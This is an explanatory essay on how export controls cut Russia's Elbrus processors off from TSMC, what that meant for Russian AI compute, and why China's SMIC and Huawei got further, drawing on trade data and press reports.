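# Russia's Elbrus Processors as a Test of Chip Export Controls and Compute Governance

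## What is Elbrus, and what happened when Russia lost its chipmaker?

Elbrus is a family of computer processors designed by the Moscow company MCST (Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies), mainly for desktops and servers that must meet the Russian government's security requirements. Boris Babayan founded MCST in 1992. It grew out of the Lebedev Institute, the Soviet laboratory that developed the first Elbrus computers in the 1970s. MCST has no factory, so until 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactured almost all its designs. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that arrangement within weeks, and MCST went about four years without a regular supply of its best processors.

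The case is relevant to AI policy because the United States and its allies use export controls against both Russia's processors and China's AI. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods and technology to named countries, companies or uses. Some researchers want to go further and steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the hardware it needs, an approach they call compute governance. "Compute" is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Both policies are based on the assumption that a state cut off from a handful of advanced factories cannot easily replace them. Elbrus is a limited test of that assumption because its chips are CPUs, general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, whereas AI developers rely on AI accelerators, chips that specialise in the parallel arithmetic of AI models.

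### How the processor works

Most modern CPUs contain circuits that work out, as a program runs, which instructions can be executed at the same time. Elbrus leaves that job to the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. The compiler groups operations into bundles before the program runs, and the processor executes each bundle in one clock cycle. The 2014 Elbrus-4S could execute up to 23 operations per cycle. This approach, called "very long instruction word" (VLIW), needs considerably less circuitry on the chip, and a compiler can spend far longer searching for a good arrangement than a processor can while running the program. The drawback is that the compiler must arrange operations without information that is available only at run time, such as how long a piece of data will take to arrive from memory.

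Software is a separate difficulty because most PC and server programs are compiled for Intel and AMD chips. Pavel Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that Elbrus runs these programs through binary translation, which converts their instructions into its own. Even with this compatibility, an eight-core Elbrus did not meet the requirements of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which evaluated it in 2021, before the cut-off.

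### Designs, factories and American tools

MCST is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. TSMC is the largest foundry. Foundries sell their technology in generations called process nodes, which they name in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips. The Elbrus-2S+ of 2011, made on TSMC's 90 nm node, had 368 million transistors. Eight-core chips followed on 28 nm, the node on which TSMC made most processors for both MCST and Baikal Electronics, the other Russian designer of PC and server CPUs. The later 16-core Elbrus-16S, on 16 nm, has 12 billion transistors and runs at 2 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Company Tapes Out 16-Core Elbrus CPU*.

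TSMC is Taiwanese, but its factories use American machines and design software, so the United States claims authority over the chips they make. Urusov writes that in February 2022 the United States banned the export to Russia of semiconductors made by anyone using American equipment or intellectual property. This kind of provision is called a foreign direct product rule. Violators risk secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for dealing with the target. The rule gives the US government leverage over foundries in countries where it has no other jurisdiction, because few could keep running without American tools and spare parts.

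### The cut-off

TSMC stopped deliveries to its Russian customers almost immediately after the invasion. The research firm Exovera examined trade data and found that TSMC last shipped to Baikal on 25 March 2022 (*Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help*, 2025).

Taiwan tightened its own export law over the following months. On 6 April the government published a list of 57 controlled items for Russia, in categories from electronics to aerospace, as the law firm Baker McKenzie describes in *Taiwan issues list of Russia-related export controls*. Exporters now needed a special permit, and those who shipped without one faced a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$102,000) or a suspension of their trading licence for up to a year, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Sanctions in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. In May Taiwan extended its ban on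 high-tech exports to Belarus.

In June, Taiwan set precise limits, barring chips with a clock above 25 MHz, more than 144 pins, or an arithmetic logic unit (the part that does whole-number sums and comparisons) at least 32 bits wide. The list also had a performance ceiling of 5 GFLOPS, or five billion calculations a second, and covered chipmaking tools, according to Rob Thubron's *Taiwan export ban limits Russia and Belarus to chips with frequencies under 25 MHz*. These limits in effect banned every processor that could run a modern computer. The Elbrus-16S runs at 80 times the permitted clock speed. Even the Elbrus-2S+, already 11 years old at the time, ran at 20 times the permitted speed and had 1,296 contacts on its package.

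In *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*, Anton Shilov quotes Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister of digital development, complaining that foreign manufacturers had refused to ship even finished Elbrus and Baikal processors. By the ministry's count, Russian firms supplied 15,000 PCs and 8,000 servers with Russian-designed chips in 2022. The count does not separate Elbrus from Baikal, so MCST's share is unknown. According to Exovera, Baikal alone had planned to import 10,000 of its new server chips in 2022 and 30,000 in 2023, but TSMC never put that chip into mass production.

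### What Russian factories can make

Russia's most advanced chip factory, Mikron's plant in Zelenograd near Moscow, works at 90 nm, a generation that Intel brought to PCs in 2004. This was true in 2022 and still true in March 2026, when *Baikal to Supply 1.5 Million Baikal-U Chips Under 1 Billion Ruble Contract* (2026), from the Russian news site www1.ru, reported that Baikal would probably have to go to Asia even for a simple microcontroller. Urusov judges that Russian plants can produce microcontrollers and specialised military and industrial processors, but nothing that could replace an Intel or AMD server chip.

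MCST had tried Mikron once. In 2014 the two companies began pilot production of the Elbrus-2SM, a home-made version of the Elbrus-2S+.

| Chip | Factory | Node | CPU cores | Clock speed | Peak GFLOPS (single precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-2S+ | TSMC | 90 nm | 2 | 500 MHz | 16 |
| Elbrus-2SM | Mikron | 90 nm | 2 | 300 MHz | 9.6 |
| Elbrus-8S | TSMC | 28 nm | 8 | 1.3 GHz | 250 |
| Elbrus-8SV | TSMC | 28 nm | 8 | 1.5 GHz | 576 |
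| Elbrus-16S | TSMC | 16 nm | 16 | 2 GHz | 1,500 |

The chips in the first two rows were made on nominally the same node, but Mikron's Elbrus-2SM ran 40 per cent slower than the TSMC version and lacked the four signal-processing cores that gave that version another 12 GFLOPS. Some of this may have been MCST's choice for a pilot product, but it suggests that a node number overstates what a less experienced factory can deliver. On paper, one Elbrus-16S does the work of more than 150 Elbrus-2SMs.

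Building something better is hard partly because Russian factories run on foreign equipment. Urusov reports that servicing machines at Angstrem, another Zelenograd chipmaker, became much harder after the United States restricted the company in 2016. Angstrem's profit from sales fell from 846.2 million roubles in 2024 to 16.5 million (about $224,000) in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026), which also describes years of failed investment across the industry. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov promised that in 2026 Russia would master its own 130 nm lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, www1.ru (2026) reported, but Mikron already makes finer circuits with imported machines.

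A newer project again relies on imported equipment. Two market sources told the Russian technology site CNews that a chip plant was being set up in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, and one of them said that lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML and American etching and implantation tools were already on site. CNews' *В России готовится к запуску новое производство чипов* (2026) also cites a June 2026 job advertisement for an engineer to set up equipment from the same brands. Experts CNews consulted expected the chips to go into drones, telecoms and industrial equipment.

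Konstantin Trushkin, MCST's deputy director for development, has said the company hopes that Russian 28 nm factories "will emerge between 2028 and 2030", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*. TSMC began serial production of the 28 nm Elbrus-8S in 2016. If everything goes to plan, MCST will be able to get roughly the same class of chip made in Russia around 2030 that it could buy in Taiwan 14 years earlier.

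### Looking for another foundry

That left foreign factories, where MCST faced a technical obstacle as well as a legal one. A chip design begins as a description of what the processor should do with each instruction, which can be reused at another foundry. But engineers must then turn that logic into a physical layout, using the new foundry's own library of basic circuits and following its rules on the width and spacing of wires. Transistors from different foundries switch at different speeds, so the engineers must check again that every signal arrives in time. They then need new masks (the stencils for printing the circuit), sample chips and testing. Urusov estimates that moving a TSMC design to another producer is "only marginally easier" than developing a new chip.

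MCST did have one advantage over its rival Baikal, its ownership of the Elbrus architecture. Baikal's PC and server chips use designs from the British company ARM, and UK sanctions in May 2022 barred ARM from granting Baikal new licences.

In July 2023, Urusov doubted that either company would find a willing partner soon. The obvious candidates were Chinese, but in March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had threatened to all but shut down SMIC, China's main foundry, if it supplied Russia. Chinese firms had also seen US sanctions cut Huawei off from key technologies and customers. Urusov thought they would probably comply with the US restrictions, and that Russia would be unable to replace its lost processors "for the foreseeable future".

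The first sign to the contrary came in late 2024, when a deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, announced that about 1,000 Baikal-S server processors had reached Russia. TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024) relayed the story from CNews. It is unclear whether anyone had made new chips. TrendForce noted that the recent deliveries included products that had been stuck abroad, which suggests old TSMC stock. Exovera leaned towards a new manufacturer, because the Russian press expected another batch at the end of 2025 and Baikal was advertising for a project manager who understood export control law. There is little evidence for either explanation, and 1,000 chips is a small number in both cases.

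The report about Elbrus is stronger. On 19 June 2026, CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026) reported that MCST had resumed deliveries of the Elbrus-2S3, a dual-core chip for laptops and industrial controllers, and of the Elbrus-16S, with production in an unnamed "friendly country". It cited four anonymous sources, two at electronics manufacturers and two senior managers at microelectronics companies. One of them said MCST had been working with equipment makers again since the spring. If they are right, Urusov underestimated someone's willingness to take the risk, but he was right that it would be difficult. The gap lasted four years, and in 2024 the industry ministry put MCST under external management because no new batches were arriving, according to www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service* (2026).

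MCST has not commented, and the factory that makes the Elbrus chips is not publicly known. In Baikal's case, Exovera reasoned that China is the only place able to make 16 nm chips that is not a close American ally or partner, and that SMIC was the most likely manufacturer. The Elbrus chips are also 16 nm, so the same reasoning would suggest they are made in China, but this is an inference that no public evidence confirms or rules out. The volumes are also unclear, because www1.ru reports thousands of the Elbrus-16S and dozens of the Elbrus-2S3 without saying over what period. No one has disclosed the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, which largely determines whether a production line makes economic sense.

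Some Elbrus hardware has appeared since. In July 2026 the Russian electronics company Sitronics announced prototypes of a server with two Elbrus-16S processors for critical infrastructure, in a notice CNews published as *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026). The prototypes are consistent with resumed supply but don't prove it, because they need only a few chips. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, had shown a miniature computer with an Elbrus-2S3 in June 2024, when MCST was still short of new batches. In September, Vedomosti's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026) reported that Russia's new Soyuz-5 rocket has an eight-core Elbrus, and that the chip is planned for two rockets due to fly in 2027. This doesn't prove that supply has resumed either, since rockets don't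 need many chips. Rockets and secure servers are among the uses for which Russia most wants its own processor.

www1.ru reports that about 97 per cent of the equipment in Russian state agencies runs on Intel chips and another 2 per cent on AMD, which leaves about 1 per cent for all other chipmakers. A thousand Elbrus-16S chips would be enough for 500 servers with two processors each, as in the Sitronics design.

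Other Russian firms may have found a quicker route. Tramplin Electronics, which registered only in April 2025, announced within a year that it had samples of its own 16-core and 32-core "Irtysh" processors. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, drawing on Tom's Hardware, pointed out in *The Russian company, which is less than a year old, boasts of…* that their clock speeds, memory and power ratings exactly match those of the LS3C6000 chips from the Chinese designer Loongson. It concluded that they were almost certainly Loongson chips with Cyrillic lettering. Tramplin says its own engineers and partners developed them, but a year is too short to design a processor, find a factory and get samples back. If dev.ua is right, Irtysh buyers would depend on China for both design and manufacture, whereas MCST still owns its design, wherever its chips now come from.

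## Did the controls hold back Russia's AI?

The controls probably did hold back Russia's AI, though Elbrus had little to do with it. Russian companies train their AI models on accelerators from the American company Nvidia, so losing access to TSMC mattered much less to them than the controls on Nvidia's chips. Those controls have made it hard for Russia to collect enough accelerators to train the most capable models. Thousands of accelerators have still reached Russia, and cheaper Nvidia modules have still ended up in Russian drones. Russia was also behind in AI before 2022, for reasons unrelated to export controls.

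### How an Elbrus compares with an AI accelerator

The Elbrus-8SV can perform at most 576 billion single-precision (32-bit) operations a second, according to MCST's programming guide, which Cutress (2020) summarised in *Russia's Elbrus 8CB Microarchitecture*. ("8CB" is the chip's Cyrillic name read as Latin letters.) Nvidia rates its H100, an accelerator from 2022, at 67 trillion at the same precision, about 116 times as many.

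AI developers mostly use numbers with fewer bits. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so much of the arithmetic can run at 16 bits or fewer, and the H100 has dedicated circuits that multiply blocks of such numbers at once. Nvidia advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that rate applies only with "sparsity", where half the values in a model's matrices are zeros arranged so that the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the peak is about 989 trillion. The comparison has to use the single-precision rate for Elbrus because it is the only peak Cutress reports.

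| Measure | Elbrus-8SV | Nvidia H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations a second, 32-bit | 0.576 | 67 | 116 |
| Trillion operations a second, 16-bit | 0.576 (32-bit rate) | 989 | 1,700 |
| The same, with sparsity | 0.576 (32-bit rate) | 1,979 | 3,400 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB a second | 68.3 | 3,350 | 49 |

The newer Elbrus-16S narrows the gap with Nvidia's H100 to about 45 times at 32 bits and 660 times at 16 bits. A server with eight H100s would still match about 5,300 Elbrus-16S chips at 16 bits. www1.ru put MCST's revived output at thousands of these chips, which together could, on paper, do at most as much AI arithmetic as one or two Nvidia servers.

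A chip reaches its peak speed only when every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle, and real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. On work limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, the Elbrus-8SV is about 49 times slower than an H100, compared with 1,700 times at peak speed. Generating text is often limited this way, because the chip has to read nearly all of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to produce each fragment of a word. If the weights fill 40 GB, an Elbrus-8SV can produce at most 1.7 fragments a second for a single user, and an H100 about 84.

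Training is even harder for Elbrus, because developers split the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. H100s in the same server do this at 900 GB a second, while the Elbrus guide gives no speed for the links in its four-processor servers, Cutress notes. Most AI software is also written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Matrix multiplication is very predictable, so a compiler can schedule it well in advance. Elbrus may therefore get closer to its peak on AI than on ordinary programs, but that cannot make up for a several-hundredfold gap in performance.

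If TSMC had never stopped deliveries, then, Russia would have more secure office computers and servers but hardly any more AI.

### Signs of a shortage

Russia makes no advanced accelerators. Its AI supercomputers were built before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and use older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

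The Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university with an affiliated government AI office, puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* cites this estimate from the office's website as of December 2025. Taken literally, it means Russian models were then about where American models were between late 2020 and late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. A body close to the Russian state has little obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, but its estimate doesn't show how much of the gap is due to chips.

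Sberbank develops the GigaChat models, and its chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the country's most advanced chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Huawei's limited output may be one obstacle to a deal.

Even the customers MCST designs Elbrus for need foreign chips for AI. In October 2026 a working group under a Russian government subcommission proposed allowing foreign accelerators in "trusted" systems, the approved combinations of hardware and software that run state databases and critical infrastructure. It did so because there are no Russian accelerators, CNews reported. The digital ministry replied that the other agencies concerned would have to agree and that cybersecurity rules would still apply.

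Imports of AI servers seem to have collapsed as well. Many arrive by parallel import, Russia's legalised purchase of foreign goods through third countries without the maker's consent. The Russian firm Kodik estimates that parallel imports of servers with graphics processors (chips such as Nvidia's accelerators) fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026. Delivery times rose from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).

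Western controls don't explain all of that fall. In May 2026 Russia's own industry ministry removed about twenty foreign computer brands from the list of goods eligible for parallel import. Data centres suffered most, according to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026). CNews blamed the restriction for shortages of memory and other equipment, and by October the government was working on relaxing it.

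Hardware has also become more expensive. Russian server sales grew by 30 per cent in a year to 180 billion roubles while the number of machines stayed the same. CNews attributed this to the price of memory and solid-state drives. By October 2026, an Nvidia AI server could cost a Russian buyer $1 million, according to *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (Antipov, 2026), which attributed the price to a worldwide shortage as well as foreign restrictions.

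### The chips that got through

Some Russian companies still plan to use the latest Nvidia hardware. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled the Delta Sprut XL, an AI server with Intel processors and room for up to 20 Nvidia H200s (H100s with more and faster memory). Sokolov points out that both components are banned from export to Russia. Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, had admitted in May that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips", and presented the server's dense layout as the Russian contribution. Delta evidently expects its customers to be able to get H200s, but the product sheet doesn't show how many they have obtained.

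Customs records are a better guide to quantity. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) describes a study of records going back to the invasion, which the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published in December 2026. Yle found that more than 300 companies had sold Russian buyers at least $108 million worth of Nvidia products. Most of the goods were already under US or EU sanctions when they shipped, and some of the buyers supply the arms industry.

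According to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026), most of the sellers were registered in China, and others in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and Finland. Most appear in the records only once. Nearly 80 of the sellers are on US or EU sanctions lists. One Finnish company, Luminor, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive now faces charges of violating sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

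Server prices give a rough idea of how many accelerators $108 million could buy. TechSpot, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences sold Russia Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers in 2024 at an average of $260,000 each. Each server holds eight accelerators, so at that price $108 million would buy about 415 servers, or 3,300 accelerators. At the $1 million per server that Antipov reports, it would buy fewer than 900 accelerators, again assuming eight to a server. Yle's $108 million total also includes much cheaper Nvidia products, so the real number is probably well below 3,300.

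That is the maximum for the imports Yle counted, and Russia certainly imported more. The Indian company alone shipped 1,111 servers, worth around $300 million, between April and August 2024. According to records, 998 of them contained H100s, and if fully equipped, those would hold almost 8,000 of the chips. Yle's total evidently leaves this trade out, perhaps because the paperwork listed the goods as Dell servers. Reuters' statement that sanctions have "halted" Russia's imports of chips for training AI is therefore too strong.

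Other trade is missing from the records, and nobody has published a reliable total for it. Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95 per cent in 2024, yet one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 per cent more than in 2023. According to RBC-Ukraine, the media outlet Gamers Nexus has also described a network of shell companies that moved H100s and H200s to Russia through China.

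Yle's ceiling and the Indian shipment add up to about 11,300 accelerators. In 2024 the American company xAI was running about nine times as many, 100,000 H100s, in one cluster in Memphis, and the largest sites have grown several times larger since. Kazakhstan is a closer comparison. The Kazakh bank Freedom Holding said in October 2026 that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips for its first cluster. At eight chips per server, that is up to 2,400 accelerators, which is comparable to the total Yle found in almost five years of Russian imports.

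The eight thousand H100s in the Indian shipment could in principle, if pooled, have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak for three months, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. There is no public evidence that the buyers did pool the chips, and even together they could not have trained a frontier model of 2026 in any reasonable time.

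### Enough for drones, too few for the frontier

Analysts disagree about what the controls have achieved. Urusov predicted in 2023 that Russia's computing power would shrink. Steven Feldstein and Fiona Brauer, also writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found in 2024 that Russia's chip imports had recovered. Both can be right, because total chip imports don't measure the capacity to train AI. Russia imported more than $1.7 billion of US and European chips in 2023, according to TechSpot, and a country can spend that much without acquiring a large AI cluster.

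Weapons account for much of the difference. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and cameras, in Russia's V2U drone, in a variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed and in an S-71M cruise missile. They dated the missile's module to March 2025, three years into the war. Sokolov writes that the V2U uses the module to navigate without GPS and to coordinate with other drones in a swarm.

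Nvidia says it sells these modules to students, developers and startups. In 2024 it priced the cheapest Jetson Orin kit at $249. The $108 million that buys at most 3,300 accelerators would buy more than 400,000 of these kits, before any middleman's markup. A drone needs only one module, and a few hundred drones are useful to an army, whereas a frontier model needs tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, with fast links between them and a steady supply of spares. A trade made up mostly of one-off sales by small intermediaries therefore suits drone makers far better than AI labs. Sokolov similarly concludes that Russia cannot scale up its reliance on smuggled hardware but has still fielded AI-enabled weapons.

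Urusov's forecast needs one correction. The number of servers sold in Russia held steady in the year to mid-2026, which suggests that the country's total computing power has stagnated or grown slowly, though it has certainly shrunk relative to that of the United States and China.

### Other explanations for the lag

Some of Russia's lag must predate the controls. If Russia had been level with the leaders at the time of the invasion in February 2022 and then made no progress, it would have been less than four years behind when the Higher School of Economics made its estimate in December 2025. A five-year lag therefore could not have developed entirely after the invasion. Even a three-year lag, from the same starting point, would mean that Russian developers had made less than a year's worth of progress since then, although Sberbank launched GigaChat and several later versions of it in that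 period.

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, mainly blames Russia's institutions. He cites the historian Loren Graham, who told a Sberbank panel in 2016 that Russia invents things but fails to commercialise them because property rights are weak, courts are not independent and politics is not competitive. Russia's research and development spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. But Kiselev also writes that the war, sanctions and emigration have all widened the technological gap.

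Kiselev's best example is Nebius, a Dutch-based company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Volozh could not have done this in Russia, which suggests that Russia's problem was not a lack of talent. But working from the Netherlands gave him both reliable courts and legal access to Nvidia's chips, so his success there is consistent with both Kiselev's explanation and the export controls. The case also shows what Russia loses when specialists emigrate, and many left because of the same war that brought the controls.

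Money was scarce before the war too. In 2020 the Russian stock market was worth 45 per cent of GDP, against 80 per cent in China and 195 per cent in the United States, by Kiselev's figures. Borrowing has since become very expensive. The Bank of Russia's key rate reached 21 per cent in October 2024. At that rate, a $1 million loan to buy a server costs $210,000 a year in interest, while newer chips quickly reduce the server's value. These costs would slow investment even if Nvidia could sell to Russia freely.

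Electricity is a less convincing explanation at Russia's present scale. Putin told Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026 that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race. But an H100 draws at most 700 watts, so 11,300 of them need about 8 megawatts, or perhaps 16 with cooling and other equipment, which is the load of one medium-sized data centre. A grid connection near Moscow may well be hard to get, but Russia as a whole would run short of accelerators long before it ran short of power for them. Electricity would be a much more serious constraint with 100,000 accelerators.

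Ukraine's drone strikes came too late to explain the lag. In October 2026 drones hit Sberbank and Yandex data centres that made up roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The companies restored most services within weeks, though Yandex permanently lost 3 per cent of the affected customer data, and full repairs could take up to six months. The strikes and the controls will now reinforce each other, because owners must replace any destroyed accelerator through parallel import, at current prices and with a six-month wait. Their alternative is to move the work to a data centre abroad, which Putin has since allowed.

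## Why has China got further than Russia?

China has got further mainly because it already had a capable foundry, SMIC, which could keep buying most of the foreign machines it needed. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, lost access to TSMC in 2020, two years before MCST did. By 2023 SMIC was making modern phone processors for Huawei, and in 2026 Huawei is on course to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators. The Ascends' total computing power is still less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's output, and about a third of them need foreign memory.

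### How Huawei lost TSMC

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors. Both designed the chips themselves and had TSMC make them, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published in 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei responded by designing replacements for the American chips and ordering them from foundries outside China. In May 2020 the department applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei's designs, as it would to Russia's chips in 2022. In August 2020 it extended the rule to any chip made with American technology and sold to Huawei.

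Huawei had time to build up an enormous stockpile because the rules tightened in stages, whereas MCST had only a few weeks to do so. Huawei still suffered severe damage. Its revenue fell by 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones, compared with 240 million in 2019. In August 2023 it released the Mate60 Pro, with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. MCST needed about four years to get its chips made again, apparently abroad.

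### What China had that Russia lacked

SMIC began work on the process behind that phone chip by early 2020, and by July 2022 it was selling simpler 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency. Russia's best factory was still at 90 nm. The Chinese government has put more than $100 billion into semiconductors, according to CSIS. SMIC also had experienced staff, including engineers from TSMC, and received technical advice from abroad.

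The American rules on equipment were weaker than they looked. From December 2020 the Commerce Department by default refused licences to supply SMIC with any item "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nm and below. But factories can reuse most of their machines, sometimes more than 90 per cent, from one generation of chips to the next, so very little equipment met that definition. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even a tenth of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs. SMIC therefore reached 7 nm with imported tools, many of them American.

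China also had far more demand at home. The Russian market for graphics-based AI accelerators was worth 62.7 billion roubles (roughly $800 million) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, and the best-selling model was the RTX 4060, a gaming card. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has committed $5.6 billion to one model of Huawei chip. Large orders spread the cost of designs and masks over more chips and give a foundry the practice it needs to reduce defects. MCST's revived production is in the thousands of chips, which does little to spread those costs or give a foundry practice.

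### Making 7 nm chips without the best machines

A lithography machine shines light through a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The light changes the resist, a developer washes part of it away, and etching cuts the exposed pattern into the material below. The narrowest line a machine can print is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35. That gives a limit of 36 nm, and nearer 40 nm in practice. Since each line needs a gap of about the same width, the lines repeat every 80 nm or so. On a 7 nm-class chip, the finest wires repeat about every 40 nm.

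Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print such wires in one exposure. ASML is the only supplier, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China. SMIC instead builds up a layer from several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning:

1. Engineers divide the layer's pattern between two masks, so that neighbouring lines on each mask are twice as far apart.
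2. The machine exposes the first mask, and etching cuts its lines into a hard film on the wafer.
3. The wafer gets a fresh coat of resist, and the machine exposes the second mask with its lines falling in the gaps between the first set.
4. A second etch completes the pattern in the film, which then serves as a stencil for the chip itself.

For regular patterns, a foundry can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two lines of film in its place. Repeating the process gives four. TSMC began mass-producing 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV.

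Every extra step takes machine time and can add a defect, and the second mask must line up with the first to within a few nanometres. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 lithography layers. It assumes 15 advanced machines, each exposing 165 wafers an hour. Running non-stop, these machines could complete about 30,000 wafers a month (15 × 165 × 24 × 30 ÷ 60). For a 5 nm-class process, it estimates that working without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 per cent and the total cost of processing a wafer by about 20 per cent, before counting the extra defective chips.

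Those defects matter most for large chips. If they fall randomly at a density *D*, the yield, or share of chips without defects, is about *e*^(−*DA*) for chips of area *A*. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² chips would work. By the same formula, the yield would be 18 per cent at 665 mm², the size of each of the two main pieces of silicon, or dies, in Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C. At about 400 mm², the size of the dies in the new Ascend 950, it would be 35 per cent. Huawei hasn't published its real yields, but it probably made the dies smaller to improve them.

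SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to the finished chip, compared with three months at similar TSMC nodes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

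### The Ascend 950

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same computing die. The 950PR, available since early 2026, has 128 GB of cheaper, slower memory. It suits the stage when a model reads the whole prompt at once, where arithmetic is the main limit. The 950DT has faster memory for training and for generating the answer, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026 (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, keynote at Huawei's annual conference).

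| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations a second, 4-bit | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 |
| Memory, GB | 144 | 288 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB a second | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100, which was released in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, presumably because the Ascend can also calculate at 4 bits and the two Nvidia chips can't. The 950DT has slightly faster memory than the H100. Running a model with 40 GB of weights, the 950DT could generate up to 100 fragments of text a second for one user, compared with 84 on an H100 and 1.7 on an Elbrus-8SV.

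Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's standard rack. The Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as the comparable Nvidia system. Huawei said customers had more than 1,000 of these 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Software remains a weakness. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

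### How much China makes, and from whose parts

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's 2026 output would have the same peak performance as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million, a ratio of about 1 to 26.

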